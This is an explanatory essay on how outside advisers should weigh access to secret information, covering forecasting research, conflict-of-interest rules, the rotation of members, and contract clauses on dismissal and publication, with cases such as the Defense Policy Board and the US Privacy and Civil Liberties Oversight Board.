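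The study usually cited for the 30 per cent figure came out after the column. In it, Seth Goldstein, who managed the programme at IARPA, and his colleagues (2015) compared the project with the classified market on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the project, report that the project's best methods were 34.7 per cent more accurate than the market. But fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when the column appeared, so the 30 per cent figure probably came from somewhere else, and they don't know where. Goldstein's study also pooled superforecasters with ordinary volunteers, so it can't show how the superforecasters alone compared with the analysts.

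The two sides differed in how they combined forecasts as well as in their access to secret information. The project gave more weight to volunteers with good records, then pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 100%. The classified market did neither. The review *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) points out that the project also ran its own prediction market, which did about as well as the classified one, while a simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse. This is consistent with a project account quoted in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, according to which superforecasters beat the project's own market by about as much as the project beat the classified one.

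The comparison between the two markets is the most useful for a prospective adviser, because both sides combined their forecasts in a similar way and only one had secrets. The secrets gave the analysts no visible lead, though they may have helped a little while something else cancelled the benefit. Oliver, a commenter on the review, notes that Goldstein's paper lists several possible explanations for the project's lead, including the volunteers' pay and the analysts' tendency to overrate secret material. Another commenter suggests that specialists may have been forecasting outside their subjects, with an expert on the Horn of Africa guessing the price of the rouble. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) found that the gap between elite and ordinary crowds was much larger than the gap between markets and polls, so differences between the people in the two markets could easily hide a modest benefit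 from secrets.

### What secret reports did for their readers

Comparing the same people's judgements before and after they read something secret avoids that problem. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, studied 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports on sensitive subjects. Five experienced analysts who had not written any of the reports shared the reading. For each forecast, they wrote down their own probability, read the report, wrote down the probability it implied, and then gave their own probability again.

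Readers' second answers were more accurate than their first in 113 instances and less accurate in 91, a difference that could be due to chance. When readers moved towards the report's conclusion, they improved 72 times and got worse 81 times. When they moved away from it, they improved 32 times out of 37. Stastny and Lehner infer that readers learned something from the report's analysis of causes, even where its conclusion was wrong.

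Another possible explanation is that only about 18 of the 99 events happened, so a reader who lowered a probability for any reason would usually have moved it in the right direction. The study is still a reason, though not a strong one, to ask a host for its evidence as well as its conclusions.

The readers already had clearances and years of experience, so the study measured what one more report adds. A newcomer with no secret information might gain more, or might trust the reports too much. Better evidence is scarce, partly because the American agencies do not systematically check how accurate their estimates are, as Friedman and Zeckhauser complain in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*.

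### Facts that only insiders have

The questions in these studies had answers that the public could eventually see. The administrators of the classified market settled most of its questions from news reports by the BBC, Reuters or *The Economist*. Nobody could have used such a market to ask whether a weapon has a hidden fault that its makers will never announce. A commenter in *Is insider information worth looking for?* gives the example of the Manhattan Project, where someone working on the first atomic bomb could have forecast it far better than almost anyone outside, but the forecast would have stayed secret too.

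A criminal case from 2026 suggests how much one secret can be worth. American prosecutors allege that a soldier who helped plan the secret raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, bet about $32,500 on Maduro's fall in the days before it. He made a profit of more than $404,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. soldier charged with using classified intel to win $400K Polymarket bet* (2026). His stake and profit imply that other traders put the chance of Maduro's fall at only about 7%. ABC News' *Soldier charged over Polymarket trades seeks dismissal* (2026) reports that the soldier asked the court to dismiss the charges and that prosecutors urged the judge in August to refuse.

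Secrets could help to predict whether Russia would invade Ukraine in February 2022, because the answer depended on a decision in Moscow. The American government was warning of an attack, but forecasters who had only public information were unsure whether to believe it. Astral Codex Ten's *Ukraine Warcasting* records that the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of an invasion at 44% on 31 January, and that Manifold, a play-money market, put it at 36% only ten days before the invasion. *Predicting a global catastrophe* reports that Metaculus had passed 75% by 19 February.

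The course of the war after Russia invaded depended on how well each side fought. CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine War* describes leading experts as very confident and wildly wrong about how it would go. They could have learned from a copy of the Russian war plan that an attack was coming, but not how hard the Ukrainians would resist, because the Russian planners didn't know that either.

Restricted information is therefore most valuable when the answer is a fact that somebody already knows. It helps less when the answer depends on how people will behave, and it can't settle how much risk is acceptable.

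### A test of what access would add

Before accepting access, the adviser should write down each question the host wants answered, what public evidence shows about it, and which restricted item could change the answer. They should also write down what that item would have to show to change it, because otherwise almost any file can seem important afterwards.

| Question | Answer from public evidence | Restricted item that could change it | What it would have to show |
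|---|---|---|---|
| Would a fire in one tank spread to the next? | Probably (70%) | The ministry's fire tests | Tanks stayed intact for two hours |
| Will there be a serious leak in the next five years? | Probably not (20%) | The depot's incident log | More than one near miss a year |
| Could the school empty in ten minutes? | Probably not (30%) | None, since anyone can time a drill | |
| Is a one-in-a-thousand yearly risk acceptable beside a school? | No | None, since this is a judgement about values | |

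Hale should ask for the fire tests and the incident log. She should refuse a weekly intelligence briefing if the ministry offers one, because it could not change any of her four answers. Francis Bator's plea to Kissinger to keep outsiders "casually informed" would have failed the same test.

The answers should be numbers wherever possible. *Value of Precision* found that replacing numerical probabilities with the kind of phrases intelligence analysts use consistently made forecasts less accurate. Phrases also make it hard to tell later whether an answer has changed. In Stastny and Lehner's study, two or more people read the same report for 83 of the forecasts, and their interpretations differed by at least 50 percentage points on 22 of those.

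An outsider like Hale may not know which restricted items exist, but she can still ask for "any fire test on tanks of this type", and the ministry can give her a list of what it holds without showing her the contents. If neither side can name a kind of evidence that would matter, the ministry is probably offering access for some other reason, such as to give a favourable report more authority.

An item passes the test if it could change an answer, even when the adviser expects that it won't. Suppose the ministry says the tanks passed their fire tests and the town doesn't believe it. If Hale reads the results and confirms the claim, the town has learned something, provided she would also have reported a failure.

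The host should fill in the same table, because each unnecessary item it shows the adviser risks a leak for no benefit. Where the last two columns are empty, the host can ask for a public review instead, so that everyone can check the reasoning.

### A single review or a standing role

A single review suits a question that an adviser can answer from one set of files. The adviser has no future access to protect, so they lose little by speaking out, and in a few weeks they have little time to grow fond of the host's staff. But if Ellsberg was right, newcomers are the most likely to overrate secret material. The host also chooses when to ask and what to ask about. A secrecy agreement can last for life, so a month of reading may limit what the adviser can say for decades afterwards.

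A standing role makes sense when the evidence keeps changing, as it does for a reviewer of how police use their powers. Someone who returns each year can notice that a promised repair never happened or that a table has disappeared from a report. The drawback is that the adviser now has a role to lose. A host can keep some of the benefit of experience, and give advisers less to lose, by hiring experienced people for separate studies, each with its own question and end date, much as JASON's members take on problems for a summer. But if the same people hope to be invited back every year, they are in effect in a standing role, even if each contract covers only one study.

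Hale's table supports a single review of the fire tests. The incident log will keep growing, but a second short review in two years could cover the new entries.

### A few documents or general access

An adviser with narrow access has fewer secrets to keep and can therefore speak more freely. An adviser who has read only the fire tests, for example, can discuss evacuation in public without anyone suspecting that the argument came from a classified file. A nervous host is also more likely to agree to show one set of papers than to open the whole archive.

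A host who chooses the papers can leave out the alarming ones. Suppose the depot has 40 incident reports and eight of them are alarming. If the ministry picks seven to show Hale, it can avoid all eight. If she draws seven at random from a complete list, she has an 82% chance of seeing at least one. An adviser with narrow access should therefore insist on seeing a full list, choosing from it, and reading any other document that the chosen ones cite.

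David Anderson's review of closed court hearings shows that narrow access can work. The files on seven cases were enough for him to reach a view on the one question he was reviewing, and general access would have taken much longer.

General access is better when the aim is to find out whether the host is hiding something, because nobody can name in advance the document that would reveal an unknown problem. The New York Fed's examiners had this difficulty at Goldman Sachs. An overseer should usually ask for general access, but an adviser on a specific technical problem usually shouldn't.

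### Clearing only some of the members

A panel can also give access to only some of its members and have the others judge the same questions from public evidence. The members without access can criticise the host freely, and their judgements can be compared with those of the members who have it. If both groups put the chance of a fire spreading at about 70%, the files added little on that question, and the host may not need to show the files next time. If the group with access says 20% while the other says 70%, the group with access should be able to name the item that made the difference, and another expert with clearance can check whether it justifies the change.

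All panel members should write down an estimate before any of them reads the files, and those with access should then answer separately from those without. It is best to choose at random who gets access, because if the ministry picks the members it likes, the comparison will reflect differences between people as well as the effect of the files. Even with random selection, a modest gap between the two groups is weak evidence of an effect when the panel has only ten members.

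Officials may ignore the group without access. The classified prediction market made more accurate forecasts than traditional intelligence reports, but one of the 25 national security professionals whom Samotin and her colleagues interviewed estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports ever cited it. Of the 25, 60% gave answers that pointed to bureaucratic politics as an obstacle, and 56% to a lack of interest in probabilities. The panel's terms should therefore name an official who must reply to both groups.

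Giving every panel member access is reasonable if nearly all the relevant evidence is secret, since members without access would have little to judge. It also avoids having members with clearances stop listening to those without them, as Ellsberg warned Kissinger he would. But then nobody on the panel can say what an informed outsider would have concluded.

### A decision with numbers

Suppose the ministry will either replace the depot's tanks or install a better system for putting out fires, and Hale must decide whether to accept access before advising on the choice. Choosing the better option would save £20 million in costs and expected damage. The ministry follows such advice about half the time, so changing her advice from wrong to right is worth £10 million, and changing it from right to wrong costs the same.

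Based on her table, Hale thinks there is a 20% chance the files would change her conclusion. The fire tests are fairly clear evidence, so she expects nine in ten changes to be for the better. That gives an 18% chance of correcting a mistake and a 2% chance of introducing one. The net chance of improvement is 16%, which makes access worth £1.6 million.

Without access, she would campaign for a local fire crew. She gives the campaign a 10% chance of winning an improvement worth £10 million, so its expected value is £1 million. If she accepts access, she can still quote public sources, but she expects the secrecy duty to reduce her effect by 60%, a loss of £0.6 million. The expected value of accepting is therefore £1 million higher than that of declining.

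All these figures are guesses, so she should vary them one at a time.

| Input | Hale's estimate | Plausible range | Net value of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net chance that access improves her conclusion | 16% | 2% to 24% | −£0.4 million to +£1.8 million |
| Value of a correct change | £10 million | £5 million to £20 million | +£0.2 million to +£2.6 million |
| Cost of lost public criticism | £0.6 million | £0.2 million to £1.2 million | +£1.4 million to +£0.4 million |

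The total is most sensitive to the value of a correct change, but only the net chance of improvement can change whether access is worthwhile. Access stops being worthwhile when that chance falls below 6% (£0.6 million divided by £10 million). The low end of its range comes from Stastny and Lehner's readers, whose changes of mind were right 113 times in 204. If Hale's were right only as often, a 20% chance of changing her conclusion would give a net chance of improvement of only about 2%.

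Hale should therefore focus on finding out what the fire tests measured, which would help her decide more than a better estimate of the money at stake. She could also ask for access to the fire tests alone. If the secrecy duty covered nothing else, she might lose only £0.2 million worth of public influence, and the break-even chance would fall to 2%. A prominent critic whose silence would cost £2 million would need a net chance of at least 20%, so a critic with Hale's 16% should decline access.

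## Choosing, paying and rotating the advisers

The host usually chooses its advisers, pays them and decides when they leave. This lets it get the advice it wants without asking anyone to change their opinion.

### Who appoints

American law lets the host choose its advisers but sets some limits. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*. The Act also calls for safeguards to stop the appointing authority, or any special interest, from inappropriately influencing the advice, according to the text in GSA's *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (2013).

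These duties are weaker than they sound. They clearly bind committees that Congress creates, but the National Academies point out that they apply to the executive branch's own committees only "to the extent they are applicable", a phrase the Act does not define. An agency that sets up a committee at its own discretion must write a plan for balancing it, according to GSA's *Membership Balance Plan Guidance* (2011). But courts have mostly declined to enforce balance or have deferred heavily to the agency, because the Act gives them no way to measure balance. For example, a panel on a fuel depot could be balanced between fire engineers and chemists but include no one who thinks the depot should close.

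A host has less power to choose sympathetic advisers if someone else draws up the list of candidates and the final choice is by lot. Suppose 12 engineers are qualified to sit on Ruth Hale's panel, and half of them think the depot is safe. A ministry that picks the five members itself can fill every seat from that half. If it draws five names at random, the chance of that is less than 1% (6 in 792). One side would still get at least four of the five seats in about one draw in four, so it would be better to draw separately from each half.

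The ministry needs a veto because it has to trust these people with secrets. But it could veto the six engineers who think the depot unsafe and end up with its five friends again, so it should have to give written reasons for each veto to whoever keeps the list. Letting members choose their own successors, as JASON does, stops the host from filling the panel with its favourites, though the members may choose people much like themselves.

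### Who pays

An unpaid post leaves the host no fee to withhold, but its rewards are access and standing, so it will appeal most to people who value those highly or can earn money from them elsewhere. A modest flat fee from a fund that the host does not control, like the one in the Gujarat pollution trial, would attract a wider range of candidates without giving the host a new means of pressure.

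The fund should also pay for the whole term even if the host ends the appointment early. If Hale earns £10,000 a year and has four years left, dismissal would otherwise cost her £40,000. With the guarantee, she would lose only her access. The fund's managers could stop paying a member who never turns up, but the ministry should have no say in that decision.

### Which interests American law covers

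Outside experts on federal committees usually count as special government employees, who work for the government for no more than 130 days a year. A criminal statute bars them from taking a substantial part in any "particular matter" that could affect their own finances or those of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner, an employer or an organisation with which they are discussing a job. The statute does not cover members who represent a group, such as a trade association. In 2004 GAO's *Federal Advisory Committees* concluded that agencies needed more guidance on keeping committees independent and balanced.

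A "particular matter" is one focused on specific people or a small, identifiable class of people, which excludes broad policy. A member who owns shares in a missile manufacturer could not advise on that company's contract but could advise on whether the country should go to war.

An agency can also waive the ban under the U.S. statute *18 USC 208*, but the decision is made by the official responsible for the appointment, who already wants the adviser. To grant the waiver, the official reads the member's financial report and certifies in writing that the need for the member's services outweighs the potential conflict.

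Conflict-of-interest rules are hardest to check when a committee meets in secret. Meetings are normally open, but ACUS's *Federal Advisory Committee Act* notes that they have the same exemptions as other federal meetings, which cover classified subjects. Most members' financial reports are also confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a member's company came up in discussion or, if it did, whether the member left the room.

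### The Defense Policy Board

The Defense Policy Board advises the American defence secretary. In 2003 its members were unpaid experts and former officials with access to classified information (Labaton, 2003, *Pentagon Advisor Is Stepping Down*). A senior Pentagon official chose them with the secretary's approval. The Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit news organisation, found that nine of them had ties to defence contractors.

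Richard Perle, a former assistant defence secretary, became chairman of the Defense Policy Board in 2001. He resigned as chairman in March 2003, after the press revealed that he had met a Saudi arms dealer and had a contract to advise Global Crossing, a bankrupt telecommunications company that needed the Pentagon's permission to sell itself to Chinese investors. He stayed on as an ordinary member at the defence secretary's request. Democracy Now!'s *Perle Resigns From Defense Policy Board* (2004) reported that he left in February 2004, after 17 years on the board.

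The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Alleged Conflicts of Interest and Misuse of Public Office* (2003) confirmed most of the outside activities and found that none of them broke the rules. Investigators interviewed members and read summaries of the board's meetings, and found no sign that the board had discussed any particular matter involving Perle's clients. They thought he had arguably represented two companies, Global Crossing and the satellite firm Loral, in matters pending before the government. But if an adviser hasn't worked on a matter himself, the ban on such representation applies only if he has served more than 60 days in the past year, and the board met for eight days.

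Perle had also signed an affidavit for Global Crossing stating that his chairmanship gave him special insight into defence and "intimate knowledge" of it. Taken literally, this wording appeared to break the rule against using public office for private gain. Several witnesses supported his account that he had objected to the wording and signed a second version only after someone wrongly assured him that it had been removed. Global Crossing never filed the affidavit in court and never paid him, so the investigators treated his signing it as a careless oversight.

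They also considered whether his activities would look improper to a reasonable person who knew the relevant facts, including the ethics rules for part-time advisers. Someone who judges appearances by those rules will rarely think that lawful conduct looks improper. The inspector general made no recommendations.

None of this shows that Perle's business interests changed his advice. He also argued, sensibly, that the government needs people with outside experience and that they can step aside when the board discusses something in which they have an interest. But stepping aside doesn't remove the commercial value of the seat. Whoever drafted the affidavit evidently thought the chairmanship made Perle more useful to a client. An adviser in that position has a financial reason to stay on good terms with the host, even though the post is unpaid. The investigators asked whether Perle's clients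 could gain from his work on the board, but the rules gave them no reason to ask what he would lose by leaving it.

### When declaring an interest helps

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to declare it and carry on, but Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that this can make advice worse. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. In the study, 147 students played a game in which "estimators" earned money for accurately guessing the value of jars of coins. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from a metre away, while "advisers" examined it closely and sent them a suggested figure. Some advisers were paid more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed too high. Some estimators whose advisers were paid more for high guesses saw a note in large bold type explaining how the adviser was paid.

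| Average over six jars (true value $18.16) | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure roughly doubled how much these advisers exaggerated. The researchers suggest two reasons. Advisers inflated their advice because they expected estimators to discount it. They also felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing. Estimators did seem to discount the advice more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

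The result is harder to interpret because people tend to undervalue jars of coins. Inflated advice therefore pushed the average guess towards the truth, and with disclosure the average was almost exactly right. Estimators still did worse with disclosure because their individual guesses were more scattered. Cain therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which they could judge better. Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested $236,137 on average without disclosure and $255,394 with it. Cain reports that disclosure affected each side's earnings in much the same way as in the first experiment.

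*Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found both a bad effect of disclosure and a good one. Advisers knew how many of the 900 dots in a grid were filled in, while the people they advised could see only nine dots. When advisers had no choice about the conflict of interest, disclosing it again made their advice worse. Their advice was too high by 92 dots on average when the conflict was disclosed, and by 29 when it was kept secret.

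The researchers then let new advisers choose between earning $5 if the person they advised guessed accurately and $10 if that person guessed far too high. When the choice would remain secret, 63% took the conflicted payment, but only 33% did when they had to disclose it. The share of people who ended up with an accurate answer rose from 14% to 35%. In a third experiment, with university alumni as advisers, disclosure cut the share who accepted the conflict from 39% to 16%. Some of the alumni could decide whether to disclose, and all of those who had refused the conflict chose to say so.

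The results differ because advisers had different options once they knew about the disclosure. In the coin game they could only decide how far to exaggerate. When Sah and Loewenstein let them refuse the conflict, many did so to have nothing to declare. This benefit doesn't depend on readers correcting for bias, which they do badly. It also avoids a problem that Cain and Banker (2020) describe in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*: many experiments that favour disclosure make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. But these advisers gave up only a few dollars, and a consultant with a large contract at stake might be less willing to refuse a conflict.

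A panel should collect declarations before it appoints anyone, while candidates still have time to sell shares or end a contract. If a candidate can't or won't give up an interest, somebody else should handle the matters it affects, even if the candidate has declared it. It also helps if someone other than the adviser discloses the conflict. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) found that people feel pressure to follow conflicted advice because rejecting it might suggest that they think the adviser is biased. The pressure was weaker when the disclosure came from an outside source.

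### Access as an interest to declare

An adviser's wish to keep access is a conflict of interest that they can't remove without leaving. Merely declaring "I value my place on this panel" could do as much harm as the note in the coin game. But advisers can give up many of the things that make the place valuable to them, such as the chance of another term or the use of the title in business. Those are worth declaring for the same reason as shares.

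Rules about money miss most personal ties, but some organisations already ask about them. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, had its grant investigators list close friends, former employers and professional mentors as well as financial interests, and update the list at least once a year. Its lawyers then decided whether telling colleagues about a tie was enough, or whether an independent reviewer should look at the grant or the investigator should withdraw.

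Declarations should cover checkable facts, because few people can accurately report how much they enjoy being important. Hale's declaration might look like this.

| Interest | What she would declare | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Talks, biographies and business documents in the past year that mentioned her seat | She removes the seat from anything that sells her services |
| Friendship | Ministry staff she sees socially, or who have been her mentors | Another member leads on those people's work |
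| Career prospects | Any job, contract or grant she has discussed with the ministry or its contractors, or plans to seek within two years | She ends the discussions or steps aside |
| Being invited back | Whether she wants another term or a place on another panel, and anything the ministry has said about it | She gives up reappointment in writing |

Perle's affidavit would have belonged in the first row. Someone outside the ministry should keep the register, because if the ministry knew which members hope for a job, it would know whom it could pressure. The keeper could publish the entries about status and careers but keep those about friendships private.

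A form this broad could put off good candidates, and trivial entries could make important ones easy to miss. So Hale needs to list only the ties that a harsh report could damage. She should list the depot commander she plays tennis with, but she needn't list an old classmate in the ministry's pensions office.

### How long members should serve

Rotation limits how long such ties can build up. The best-documented rules come from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants. The inspectors usually live nearby, and the NRC (2022) discourages them from joining social activities that involve plant employees.

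| Role | Longest stay | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear resident inspector | Ten years at one site (seven until the change approved in 2025) | Can work at another site |
| Examiner in charge of a large US national bank | Normally five years | Moves to another assignment |
| Lead or reviewing audit partner for a US listed company | Five years | Five years away from that client |
| Audit firm for an EU listed company | Ten years, though countries may allow longer | Four years away from that client |

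The nuclear limit rose because the NRC was struggling to fill the posts, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2025). The commission has other ways to keep inspectors objective. Its rules for fuel factories, in the NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026), require inspectors to spend at least a week each year at another site. A promotion doesn't restart the ten-year limit, and inspectors should not normally return to a site they have left. Managers must also watch inspectors at work and record their objectivity every year. The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* defines objectivity as freedom from antagonism as well as partiality, and long contact can produce either. The rules are not easy to follow, though. In April 2026 the NRC (2026) reported a red rating on its own measure of whether inspectors were getting varied experience.

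Research on auditors gives mixed support for rotation. Carey and Simnett (2006) found that Australian audit partners who had been with a client for more than seven years were less likely to warn that a struggling company might fail. They found no such decline in quality when they measured it by unusual accounting adjustments, another common method. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found that Chinese auditors corrected clients' draft accounts more often in a partner's last year before compulsory rotation and in the successor's first year. The departing partner may have been more careful because somebody new was about to read the files. But Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021), using confidential inspection data on American audits, found no evidence that quality fell as partners stayed longer, and little evidence that a new partner's fresh look improved it.

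These studies may disagree partly because partners face different penalties for bad work in different countries. The American result also comes from a system with a five-year limit, so it can't show what would happen after fifteen years. The evidence is good enough to justify some limit, but not to determine its length.

Rotation also has drawbacks. A new member needs someone to explain the files, and the people best able to do so are often the host's staff, who may have been there for decades. Ellsberg's estimate of how long newcomers take to learn implies that a three-year term would remove members just as they became hard to mislead. A rotated inspector can use the same expertise at the next plant, but a departing panel member may have nowhere else to use it, since Hale's ministry may have only one panel on fuel depots.

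Staggered terms reduce the loss of experience when advisers rotate. Suppose Hale's panel has five members who each serve five years, with one leaving every year. Just after each change, the members have an average of two years' experience, and the newest can learn from the other four. If all five left together at the end of their terms, the average would fall from five years to none, and the new panel would have to learn everything from the ministry.

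Fixed terms also mean that members lose less by criticising, provided they can't be reappointed. With the figures used earlier, a member who speaks out can expect to lose about half a year's access, averaged over a five-year term, compared with 2.7 years' in an open-ended post. When terms are staggered, every annual report has one author with no access left to lose. Staggering also slows down a minister who wants a friendlier panel, because only two seats would fall vacant in two years. It wouldn't stop a minister from closing the panel, as Nixon did with his science advisers.

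### Jobs afterwards

A member in the final year of a term may still be looking for the next job. American law makes members of an audit team wait a year before taking a top financial post at the client. It also bars senior bank examiners, for a year after leaving their agency, from accepting pay from a bank they recently examined.

A similar one-year ban would suit Hale's panel if it covered paid work for the ministry and for the depot's contractors. It should also cover seats on the ministry's other panels, or the ministry could reward a friendly member with one. A much longer ban would be risky because the evidence on bank supervisors suggests that the hope of a later job may sometimes make an assessor more demanding, and because engineers who know about fuel tanks have few other places to work.

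The host can also make an adviser's next job matter less. When the NRC extended its inspectors' tours, it told staff to let inspectors work from home full-time for up to three years after finishing a tour. The NRC wanted to spare them an unnecessary move, but the policy also means an inspector who wants to stay in town doesn't have to ask the plant for a job.

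## Writing the terms of access, publication and departure

Even if an adviser has a fixed term and no prospect of a job with the host, the host can end their access immediately after a harsh report or keep the report from anyone outside. How easily it can do either depends on the terms agreed at the start. Advisers can bargain best before they accept, when the host wants to use their name and they have no access to lose.

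| Clause | Weak form | How it fails | Strong form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending access | The host may end access at any time | The host drops a critic without giving a reason | Someone outside the host decides, on listed grounds such as a leak |
| Length of term | Members serve "up to" five years | A bad report shortens the term | Five years, with full pay if the host ends it early |
| Questions and interviews | The host refers questions and picks the staff to interview | Nobody asks about the worst problem | The adviser chooses both, within an agreed subject |
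| Publication | The host publishes "when appropriate" | The report appears after the decision it concerns | The adviser publishes after a fixed number of days |
| Redaction | The host removes "sensitive" passages | Embarrassing passages become sensitive | The host can use only categories agreed beforehand |
| Comment on redactions | A note says that some text is missing | Readers can't tell whether it matters | The adviser says whether it changes what readers can judge |
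| Dissent | Members raise concerns in the minutes | The minutes stay secret and the report looks unanimous | Any member can attach a signed dissent |
| Second recipient | The host passes the report to its own managers | They see only the host's version | A regulator or legislature gets the full text when the host does |
| Departure | The host announces changes of membership | A resignation in protest looks like retirement | Both sides publish a notice, and the adviser can give a reason |

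### Who can end the access

Congress created the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in 2004 to check that counterterrorism programmes respect Americans' rights. It put the board inside the Executive Office of the President, and members served "at the pleasure of the President". In 2007 Congress made the board an independent agency and deleted those words. Legislators wanted to shield the board from presidential control, according to the Brennan Center for Justice's *Brief of Members of Congress as Amici Curiae* (2025), which eleven members of Congress filed in support of two dismissed board members. But Congress never specified when a president could dismiss a member.

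On 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump returned to office, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten received emails asking them to resign from the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board within two days, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). They refused, and the White House dismissed them. A judge ruled in May that this was unlawful, but in July an appeal court let the dismissals stand while the case continued. The judges wrote in the D.C. Circuit's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) that the board's statute "contains no language restricting the President's removal power". They would infer such protection only for bodies that decide cases as a court does, whereas this board analyses and advises. Advisers therefore need an explicit clause protecting them from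 dismissal more than judges do.

An explicit clause might not have protected LeBlanc and Felten from dismissal either. A 1914 law allowed presidents to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Trump could dismiss one without such a reason, as Alabama Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) explains. Later that year a judge found that Trump had broken a similar clause by dismissing a member of the board that investigates transport accidents. But she upheld the dismissal because the Constitution overrode the clause, according to RedState's *Judge Upholds Trump's Firing of NTSB Official, Rejects Racial Discrimination Claim* (2026). In November 2026 the privacy board members' lawyer was still arguing that Congress had meant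 to protect them, as Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*.

Who dismisses an official has sometimes mattered more than the reason given. Shira Perlmutter, the head of the US Copyright Office, lost her job in 2025 a day after she released a report to Congress on artificial intelligence and copyright. An appeal court put her back while her case continued, partly because the law lets only a Senate-confirmed librarian of Congress remove her. Trump had dismissed the librarian and named a Justice Department official as a temporary replacement. According to CBS News' *Supreme Court says nation's top copyright official can keep job for now*, the Supreme Court left the appeal court's order in place but did not rule on the merits.

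Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies, has similar protection. The prime minister nominates its nine members, but Parliament appoints them, and ministers cannot dismiss them.

The American rulings concern officials who exercise the president's power, so they don't stop a company from binding itself by contract. An adviser to an American agency should assume that a protected term of office may not prevent dismissal, and rely more on clauses that still apply afterwards, such as guaranteed pay and a second recipient for unfinished work.

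A host can also revoke advisers' security clearances while leaving them in their posts. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of several people, including Mark Zaid, a lawyer who has represented whistleblowers. A judge restored Zaid's clearance in December, and the government appealed. Zaid's lawyer told the appeal court that his client had received no notice, investigation or chance to appeal, according to Law & Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit*. Law & Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders* reports that, in a related case, a judge asked whether a president could revoke the clearance of every lawyer who represents the other party, and the government's lawyer agreed that courts could not review even that. The terms should therefore treat the loss of a clearance as a dismissal, with the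 same listed grounds, pay and public notice.

Dismissals can change what a body publishes even if no member changes their mind. The privacy board has five seats and needs three members to conduct oversight business. After the 2025 removals it had one, the Republican Beth Williams. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) describes a report that the board's staff issued in April 2026 on Section 702, a law that lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without a warrant. The staff largely praised the programme and warned that the FBI might miss threats if it too rarely searched the data for information about Americans. Civil liberties groups called the report one member's opinion. The board replied that it had followed rules for periods without a quorum, which its members adopted in October 2024 while they still had one.

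The staff may be right about the programme. But Williams had already told Congress in 2023 that agencies should be able to search the same data when vetting visa applicants, so the dismissals explain the friendlier report better than a drift in the members' judgement does. A panel's terms should stop the remaining members from publishing in its name once it falls below a quorum, though they could still publish under their own names.

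### Choosing the questions and meeting the staff

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee sets its own agenda. In March 2023, it disclosed that it had used its statutory powers to request information about the appointment of Lord Lebedev, a newspaper owner, to the House of Lords. It made the request independently of a House of Commons motion on the same subject.

The UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee has a weaker right to question staff than to see documents, which may not record what people said by telephone. During the inquiry behind its 2018 report on detainees, the government refused to let it question officers who had been involved at the time. The committee stopped work and published what it had, saying it could not produce an authoritative account under those conditions.

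Hosts reasonably fear that staff will stop speaking frankly if a stray remark could end up in a published report. Confidential interviews address most of this concern. David Beim got some of his most damaging evidence about the New York Fed from staff he did not name. Ruth Hale should be able to question the depot's night-shift workers without a manager in the room and report what they said without identifying them. The ministry can also limit her inquiry to the depot's safety, as long as she decides which questions fall within that subject and someone outside the ministry settles disagreements.

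### The last word on publication

In 2007, when the privacy board was still part of the president's office, its members voted unanimously to send their first report to Congress. The White House then made more than 200 revisions, according to Democracy Now!'s *Privacy Oversight Member Resigns Following Admin Censorship* (2007). Lanny Davis, a board member who had worked in the Clinton White House, resigned.

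Davis gave his reasons at a hearing recorded in the House Judiciary Committee's *Privacy in the Hands of Government* (2008). The White House had returned the edited text two days before the board was due to submit it. One deletion removed a plan to examine how the government was using its power to detain witnesses. Staff told the board that readers might connect the plan with a controversy over federal prosecutors, a political reason unrelated to secrecy. The president's lawyer, Fred Fielding, helped Davis restore most of the deleted passages. Davis still left, because he did not want to go back to Fielding every other week.

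Chris Cannon, a Republican congressman with a copy of the edits, said at the hearing that the vast majority were typographical or stylistic. A board official told Roll Call that the White House's involvement had not altered the report's conclusions (*White House Vets Privacy Report*, 2007). Both statements could be true even if a host made ten harmful edits among 190 harmless ones. But the board got its text back only because one senior official took its side.

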